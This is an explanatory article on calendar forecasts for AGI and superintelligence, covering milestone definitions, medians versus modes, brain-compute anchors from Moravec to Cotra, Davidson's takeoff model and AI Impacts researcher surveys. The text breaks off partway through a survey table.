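# Calendar dates for AGI and superintelligence: what they mean, how they are justified and why they are hard to test

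## What a dated forecast of AGI or superintelligence says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at or above human level across most cognitive work. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, company leaders, professional forecasters and bloggers predict the year when each will arrive, and people in the field call these forecasts "timelines". Some timelines are based on a survey or a forecasting website, some on a mathematical model of AI research, and some on one person's judgement. The field has no agreed test for either milestone, so forecasters each choose their own, and these differ a good deal.

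Three forecasts published in 2026 give dates ranging from 2027 to 2050. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, released its latest survey in September as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents, who answered in December 2024, gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that the experts'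 median forecast for AGI was 2050.

These forecasts concern three different events, and the numbers attached to them are of different kinds. Giving only the years makes them look like a 23-year disagreement about one event.

### Milestone, probability, year, conditions

A dated forecast consists of a milestone, a probability, a year, and any conditions on which the probability depends. Headlines tend to include only the year.

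| Forecast | Milestone | Probability | Year | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" | During 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (wording from the 2023 round) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as judged by a majority of the panel | 50% | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

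The year in a forecast means little without its probability. An unsure forecaster spreads probability over many years and can truthfully give several different dates. In February 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. "AGI by 2029" and "AGI by 2033" would both be fair headlines for that one forecast, but both would leave out the probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, reports an even wider gap, with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

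The conditions in a forecast's small print affect whether a missed date counts as a failure. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though they urge companies and governments to slow it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on the same update, notes that such a slowdown would push the dates back. So if the companies paused in January and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast would not have failed, because it assumed no such pause.

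The panel's median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying 80% by the 50% conditional chance gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. For the unconditional chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That is halfway between the panel's 50% for 2050 and its 75% for 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s, most of a decade later than 2050. This estimate is rough, because medians from two separate questions need not combine this way.

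Some forecasts give a date without defining the milestone. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction does not define AGI, so it is unclear what anyone would check at the end of the year.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages, and each gives a different threshold. It is also unclear whether the humans are typical workers or the best ones, and whether plumbing counts. The wording is loose enough that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote about it in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence partly to dispute a claim that an existing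 model had already met the definition.

AI Impacts' glossary defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is clearer than OpenAI's definition, which has "most" instead of "every", but also much stricter. Read literally, it means HLMI has not arrived while people remain better or cheaper at even one task, however much else has changed. Respondents may not all read it literally, since they put the automation of every occupation 56 years later than HLMI, although an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, also gives an older definition from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical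 human, so a date for "HLMI" could refer to either definition.

Other forecasters set the bar at top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues include learning new skills and adapting to new situations among those tasks. Cotra complains that people interpret "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to replace such phrases with numbers. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. People still have to decide what counts as one task, and the institute leaves this to a panel vote. AGI counts as having arrived when more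 than half the panel agree that it has.

TED-AI and the panel's AGI are similar enough that comparing their forecasts helps show how much of the disagreement is only about definitions. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's AGI requires less skill, yet the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039 (a 25% conditional chance, times the 80%). A cost limit and a slow vote might explain a few years of the gap. The panel also answered in April and May, before the evidence that made Lifland's group revise its dates. Still, most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. That fits Sarma and colleagues' finding that, across the field, people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

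Defining AGI by psychologists' tests avoids arguments about jobs. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who used a standard theory of human cognition to split general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted existing test batteries for AI. They compare AI systems with a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A percentage is easy to track over time, but it depends on how much weight each domain gets. A system could also do well in all ten domains and still be a poor employee, because the test items don't involve the months of connected work that jobs do.

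The 2027 forecast uses a narrower kind of milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is defined only by its ability to build AI. Lifland and colleagues place it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. (The same group's "automated coder" applies a similar test to software engineers.) Forecasters care about this milestone because AI that does AI research could speed up everything after it. The test is hard to apply because no company will ever face that choice, so an observer has to guess what a company would choose. An AI could also pass while remaining useless at nursing or selling houses, so "AGI in 2027" is a poor paraphrase of the forecast.

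Public expectations also vary widely with the choice of milestone. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These answers are compatible if AI gets very good at a few things well before it becomes adequate at most.

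Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition includes no test of skill. Later modellers often defined the change as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. This is in one way the most measurable of the targets, because statistics exist for growth but not for skill at "virtually all" tasks. It is also the slowest to confirm, because economists would need years of data and would then have to decide how much of the change to attribute to AI.

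### Superintelligence as AGI plus a takeoff

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Later definitions mostly set a stricter standard. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". An essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, summarised in the Russian article *Что будет после AGI* (2026), goes further and defines it as AI that consistently outperforms large groups of specialists on tasks that take people years. An AI could outperform every living physicist individually and still achieve less than a thousand of them working together for a decade, so a date for Genewein's version should be later than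 a date for the other two, or at least no earlier.

Forecasters usually date superintelligence indirectly. They date AGI, or the automation of AI research, and add an estimate of the takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. They generally expect human-level AI to do much of the work of building its successors, so the pace of the takeoff depends on AI systems that do not exist yet, and past trends are a weak guide to it.

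Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a worked example with their scenario *AI 2027*. The supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, sets out four milestones: a superhuman coder; a superhuman AI researcher; a "superintelligent AI researcher", vastly better than any human in that field; and ASI, vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. It estimates how long human researchers would need on their own to get from each milestone to the next, then adjusts for help from the AI already built. It also quantifies "vastly better" by making the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher twice as large as the step from an automated copy of a middling AI-company researcher to the superhuman one.

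A forecaster can date AGI simply by adding time to the date of an earlier milestone. In April 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder and added a year to get a median of 2031 for AGI, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A superintelligence date calculated by adding a takeoff time to an AGI date is subject to the uncertainty in both.

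How much time forecasters add for the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence depends on what they expect to drive it. Genewein lists four routes: larger models with more data and computing, new technical approaches, large teams of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves its own code, training methods and chips. On a cautious estimate in the essay, the number of AI agents that the available hardware can run might grow more than a thousandfold by 2030, and Genewein thinks greater speed and numbers alone could be enough for some forms of superintelligence. Genewein also mentions shortages of good data, limits on physical infrastructure, and losses from coordinating many agents. Depending on whether they give more weight to the growth or to these bottlenecks, forecasters could add anything from a year or two to a decade to the AGI date.

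### A capability exists, companies deploy it, society changes

Even with an exact milestone, a forecaster has to say which moment the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is existence, when some system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability is part of widely used products and ways of working. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states at a significant scale.

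Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labour effect until 2045" can both be right. A laboratory might have a system in 2030 that does most office work as well as people do, and employers might need another fifteen years to reorganise around it. Productivity gains from electricity in US manufacturing similarly came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* shows economists reasoning in roughly this way. On average, they gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but their forecasts of the main economic indicators stayed near existing trends.

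The reconciliation has limits. Factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors, but software spreads over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help organise its own deployment. The plausibility of a long delay also depends on the milestone. A long delay is easy to imagine under OpenAI's definition, but HLMI requires machines to do every task better and for less money than people, so fifteen years without a major effect on jobs would need a special explanation, such as a law against using them.

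Some milestones deliberately span more than one stage. Cotra proposes replacing AGI as a milestone with a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and supporting chips, power plants and robots that could keep going and make more copies of themselves if every human died. This requires both the capability and its deployment throughout the supply chain. In early 2026, Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Mowshowitz lists other events that people date when they talk about timelines, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point might come well before any effect that an economist could measure.

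### Most likely year, median year, average year

Forecasters who agree on the event, the stage and the probabilities can still quote different years. Suppose they all give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 47% spread thinly over the decades after that. One could quote 2027, the most likely single year, while another could quote 2030, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

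| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later | 47% | – |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. The median year, by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is 2030. Someone with this forecast can say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI while thinking there is an 80% chance that it won't arrive that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that the year in the title was their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

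The mean, or average, is later still, because it depends on how far away the late years are, while the median depends only on how much probability they hold. If the 47% in the tail falls on average in 2045, the mean is about 2036. If it falls on average in 2060 instead, the mean moves to about 2043, but the mode and the median don't change. If a forecaster allows any chance that AGI never arrives, the forecast has no finite mean, which is a good reason to quote medians.

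Medians can mislead when forecasters add the length of takeoff to an AGI date. Suppose the person in the table also thinks that, whenever AGI arrives, there is a 60% chance that takeoff lasts one year and a 40% chance that it lasts ten. Their median takeoff is one year, so adding the medians gives superintelligence in 2031. But for superintelligence to exist by the end of 2031, AGI must arrive by the end of 2030 (53%) and takeoff must last one year (60%). The chance of both is about 32%, well below the 50% required for a median.

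## Dates derived from the computing power of the brain

Some of the best-known dates for human-level AI come from comparing computers with the human brain. The forecaster estimates how much computation the brain does, then extends the trend in computing speed or price to find the year when a machine will match it. The method is attractive because both inputs look measurable, but the forecaster also has to assume that people with enough computing power will know how to turn it into intelligence.

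### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, used this method in the 1988 book *Mind Children* to predict human-level AI by about 2010. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky retells the argument as an imagined conversation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec began with the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated from it that the whole brain performs about 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds, which showed supercomputers reaching that speed by about 2010.

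If the brain does 100 times as much computation as Moravec thought, his date shifts by only about seven years, because the fastest computers were doubling in speed roughly every year. Among the many early misses, his is instructive because the hardware forecast, the measurable half of his argument, was good. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow, because nobody knew what program to run on them.

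Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a similar calculation in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but allowed extra time for developing the software. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. He dated human-level AI to 2029 because he expected engineers to have learned enough from brain scans by then to copy the brain's methods.

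Kurzweil's two famous dates, 2029 and 2045, refer to different events. His prediction for 2029 is that a machine will pass the Turing test by being taken for a person in typed conversation. His date for "the singularity" is 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in one year to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. That figure is a total across all machines, so on his reasoning the first superintelligence should come well before 2045. Kurzweil kept both dates in the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

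The 2029 date has unusually exact resolution criteria because it is the subject of a bet. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with each of four candidates, three people and one computer. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank the candidates by how human they seem. A win for Kurzweil would not settle whether AGI had arrived, since a machine could chat convincingly for two hours and still be unable to do most jobs.

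### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how fast a computer has to run to match a brain. Modern AI systems also need training, in which a neural network adjusts its internal settings, called parameters, over huge amounts of data. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system for a few hours. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using 2020 methods, and then when some project could afford it. She counted a model as transformative if it brought about the tenfold acceleration in growth, which would double the world economy in about four years.

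The report became the reference point for later arguments about AGI dates. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers on Cold Takes, Cotra's Open Philanthropy colleague Holden Karnofsky called it the most informative forecast of transformative AI.

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra's central estimate was that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because human designs are probably less efficient than the brain. A neural network of the usual 2020 design running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

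To get from the size of a model to the cost of training it, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

A "lesson", a simplification of Cotra's term "effective horizon", is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell which of two similar models is doing better. Under the scaling rule that Cotra took from existing systems, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many lessons.

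Cotra applied the formula to a small case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumed a model smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters, running at 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Each lesson would last an hour, since people need hours to get good at a new game, and the scaling rule gives about 60 billion lessons. Training would therefore take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Cotra suggested that this cost might be why nobody had built such a model.

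Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a lesson, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback at every word, but Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution took many generations to select for that ability, which suggests lessons lasting months or years. Developers might avoid such long lessons by splitting long tasks into short steps, or by having people grade each step. She therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long lessons.

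Cotra calculated three further anchors from biology:

- **Lifetime.** Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds (about 32 years) that a person takes to reach peak productivity. She then multiplied the result by 1,000, partly because AI systems already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.
- **Genome.** Lessons are long, but the model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes and not through every possible brain.
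- **Evolution.** Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the animals alive at any one time. That assumes 10²¹ animals, each computing about as much as a tiny worm.

Cotra then corrected for what companies had already tried. If 10²³ FLOP had been enough, somebody would probably have trained a transformative model by 2020, so she gave no probability to smaller amounts and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This correction affected the lifetime anchor most, raising its median tenfold.

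| Anchor | Typical lesson | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short lessons | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium lessons | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long lessons | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | – | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the weights are Cotra's judgement. For example, she gave an 80% chance that the long-lesson amount or less would be enough, but could see how someone else might say a third. Added up from the anchor with the lowest median, the weights pass 50% in the medium-lesson row. The median requirement is therefore around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 300 billion times as much as GPT-3's training.

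### From training cost to a year

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. At that price, a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. Cotra expected three trends to make it affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result about every 2.5 years, and the computation a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, until it approached 1% of the largest economy's output.

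A rough calculation shows how these trends lead to a date near 2050. Suppose a developer is eventually willing to spend $100 billion. In 2020 that would have bought 10²⁸ FLOP, about 6.5 orders of magnitude too few. With each of the two trends giving a doubling every 2.5 years, together they add 0.24 orders of magnitude a year and close the gap in about 27 years, around 2047.

Cotra's full model covers the range of requirements instead of one figure. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's own median was 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low, and this assumption alone keeps the probability for 2100 below 90%.

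These are probabilities that the necessary computation will be affordable, but Cotra also used them as a rough central estimate for transformative AI. She expected them to be too high for the next few years, because a project with enough computing power might still lack the right data or need years of testing. She also expected them to be too low for the distant future, because somebody would probably have found a different and cheaper route by 2075.

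The forecast depends heavily on how fast the trends run. In this simplified example, with made-up gaps, "orders" means orders of magnitude in effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms:

| Gap to close | Years at 0.35 orders a year | Years at 0.8 orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 orders | 17 | 7.5 |
| 10 orders | 29 | 12.5 |
| 14 orders | 40 | 17.5 |

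With a gap of 10 orders of magnitude, the faster growth rate brings the date forward by 16 years. It also reduces the effect of mistakes about the brain. A forecaster who underestimates the requirement by four orders of magnitude is wrong by more than 11 years at the slower rate but by five at the faster one. The growth rate therefore affects the date more than an error about the brain does, unless that error is enormous, which is possible because the anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart.

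### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now set a lower bar. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would quickly build systems that could do the rest. If AI speeds up the field tenfold, work on an automated scientist that would have taken humans ten more years takes one.

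The lower bar also made it more plausible that short lessons would be enough. Developers have enormous amounts of code to train on, and a model that writes code and runs experiments might not need to learn entirely new skills as efficiently as a person does. Cotra therefore gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough.

Cotra's other reasons concerned the inputs to her forecast. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and correcting this makes the date about four years earlier in the rough calculation above. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and AI to do some of the research. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.

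Only part of the ten-year shift therefore reflects evidence of faster progress. Making the milestone easier to reach brings its date forward even if AI improves no faster than before.

The revised probability rises by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. Some readers thought this change too abrupt. Cotra replied that AI companies could increase spending quickly only while it was still fairly low, so progress would slow if the spending boom ended without transformative AI. She also listed reasons to distrust her own revision. She might have changed her probabilities too little because a large change would make her earlier report look worse, or too much because most of her friends expected AI soon and criticised her only for dates that were too late.

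### Does the brain constrain the date?

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can get a date from this kind of comparison, however carefully they estimate the brain's computation. The arrival of AGI depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing it takes to build AGI with a given level of knowledge. A forecaster would need to know all three to derive a date. Forecasters can extrapolate the amount of computing, but they can hardly measure the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how knowledge and computing trade off.

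A trend gives a date only when the forecaster knows what level it has to reach, and Yudkowsky does not accept that the brain's computing power sets that level. He illustrates the problem with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were confirmed, nobody could use it to predict when the Earth would be destroyed, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

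He also thinks the brain is a poor guide to how much computation intelligence needs, because it is inefficient. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel an immense number of things that a fast chip could do one after another with fewer operations. The brain also computes about half a million times less efficiently than the laws of thermodynamics allow. Engineers who understood intelligence well could therefore build it with much less computation than a brain uses. Without that understanding, they might fail even with much more, as happened after Moravec's forecast.

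Yudkowsky argued that AGI will probably come from a method to which the quantities in Cotra's report, such as the number of parameters or the length of a lesson, are irrelevant. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He also pointed out that Cotra's date of 2050 was 30 years after her 2020 report. The writer Charles Platt had observed that AI forecasters always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away, and Yudkowsky took the match as a sign that psychology had influenced the estimate.

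The main reply came from Karnofsky, who argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the report sets a limit rather than a precise date. Cotra describes one expensive route to transformative AI, the brute-force training of a very large model. By the time somebody can afford that route, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by it or by a cheaper one. A new method would bring the date forward, so Cotra's year would still be a soft upper bound. Karnofsky also disputed the 30-year pattern. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less.

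Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky treats it as a warning against the whole method. Karnofsky, whose own median was about 2060 when he wrote, thought it impressive for a forecast of a technology that nobody in 1988 knew how to build. Most people then would have said human-level AI was far off, and if it arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec will have been closer than they were.

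Karnofsky's defence works only if the brute-force route would succeed. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to it probably would. AI has since kept improving with scale far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky on this point. But his defence treats the result as an upper bound, whereas Cotra herself had treated it as a central estimate. An upper bound of 2052 is compatible with AGI in 2028, 2035 or 2050, so it doesn't help anyone choose which of these to plan for.

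### Cotra's inputs against measured trends

By the mid-2020s, researchers could compare Cotra's assumptions with several years of data. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about much of what her contemporaries disputed. Most of the improvement in AI since 2020 came from more computing, and her forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar were close to what happened. Alexander still thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and he attributes the error to one input, the speed of algorithmic progress.

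Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that they became three times as efficient each year, a gain of 200%. The amount of computing also grew by a factor of 3.6 each year, so effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than the 2012 model, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to about 2.5 years for transformative AI. She thought progress would be slower there because researchers could not work directly on a task that no AI could yet do. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any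 other main part of the model.

Her adjustment explains less than a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. A 16-month halving time would have given an annual gain of about 70%, well short of 200%. Most of the error came from the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to reduce the computation required. The hardest tasks, which matter more for AGI, had more room for such reductions.

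This error is large enough to account for most of the difference between Cotra's date and current ones. The median requirement of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10²³. If effective computation grows 2.5-fold a year, closing that gap takes 29 years, until 2049. With the same estimate of the brain but Epoch's measured growth of 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11 years, until 2031.

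*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argues that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands. It says that the hard part of the forecast was always how much computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. The evidence for a serious error is weaker than the reply suggests, because correcting the growth rate alone moves the date to about 2031. But the input that failed, algorithmic progress, is a form of knowledge about how to build AI, which Yudkowsky had said was much harder to quantify than computing power.

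Cotra's original forecast has not yet failed by its own definition. She forecast when the economy would be doubling in about four years, which has not happened, and she gave it only a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander's verdict applies to the report as a forecast of AGI, which is how people commonly used it.

### Davidson's model of AI speeding up AI research

Cotra's 2020 model treats progress in chips and algorithms as trends that continue regardless of what AI can do. In 2023, Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, replaced these fixed trends with a model in which AI contributes to its own development. As Crox (2025) describes in *Takeoff speeds update*, the model starts with a curve linking effective computation to the share of tasks that AI can automate. Davidson's central estimate is that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective computation,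 and going from 20% to 100% takes another four.

The rest of the model is a feedback loop. AI that can automate some tasks attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and it also does part of the research on chips and algorithms. Both speed up the growth of effective computation, which lets AI automate more tasks, including more of the research. Four orders of magnitude would take ten years at the 2.5-fold annual growth in Davidson's original model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that with the feedback, going from 20% to 100% of jobs, weighted by economic value, would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

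According to Alexander, accounting for the feedback from AI helping with research moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Crox gives about 2040 as the original model's date for automating the whole economy. With either date, the feedback shortens Cotra's timeline by roughly ten years, even under growth assumptions that later proved much too slow.

Crox then updated two of Davidson's inputs. Replacing the old growth figures with Epoch's measurements, which Crox rounds to about 12-fold a year, moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. On its own, this change moved the date from 2040 to 2032, because it placed those systems much further along Davidson's curve. With both changes, the model put full automation in late 2028. Crox's scenarios gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with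 a mean of 2030.

The measured growth rates are solid evidence, but the 2.5% figure is closer to a guess. Crox gives a range of 1% to 10% and concedes that the figure is hard to ground in data. Yet it cuts the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude. With this figure, Crox estimates the distance to the goal from how useful current AI is, rather than from the brain as Cotra did, and relies on Davidson's curve for the rest.

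Sarma and colleagues report that models that project AI progress from computing trends now give central dates in the 2030s. These dates rely on growth that companies cannot sustain for long. Crox expects physical computing to keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, when a data centre for the next generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Until then, underestimating the computing AGI requires by a factor of ten makes the predicted date about a year too early. If growth afterwards fell to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, the same error would make it almost three years too early.

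## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a year

Each of these computing models depends on a few people's assumptions about brains, chips and algorithms, whereas a survey gathers the judgements of many researchers, however they reached them. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions have stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the series also shows how opinion has changed.

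AI Impacts surveys researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it drew them from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 took part, up from 352 in 2016. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, contacted about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the 2016 rate only as "somewhat higher". Portfolio reports that for the latest round, in December 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

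### From three answers to one year

In the 2023 round, 1,714 respondents answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. Another 774 answered a question about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey told both groups to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". If hospitals refused to use a robot surgeon that was better and cheaper than human surgeons, surgery would still count as automatable.

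Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To show how each person's probability rises over time, Grace's team fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve with two adjustable settings, to that person's answers. The team then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

That year can be far from what a typical respondent thinks. Suppose five people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The average is about 33%, but the middle person says 5%. So "50% by 2047" doesn't mean that half the researchers expect HLMI by 2047.

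### The dates from 2016 to 2024

These are the years in which the average probability reached 50%. The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and the last from Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
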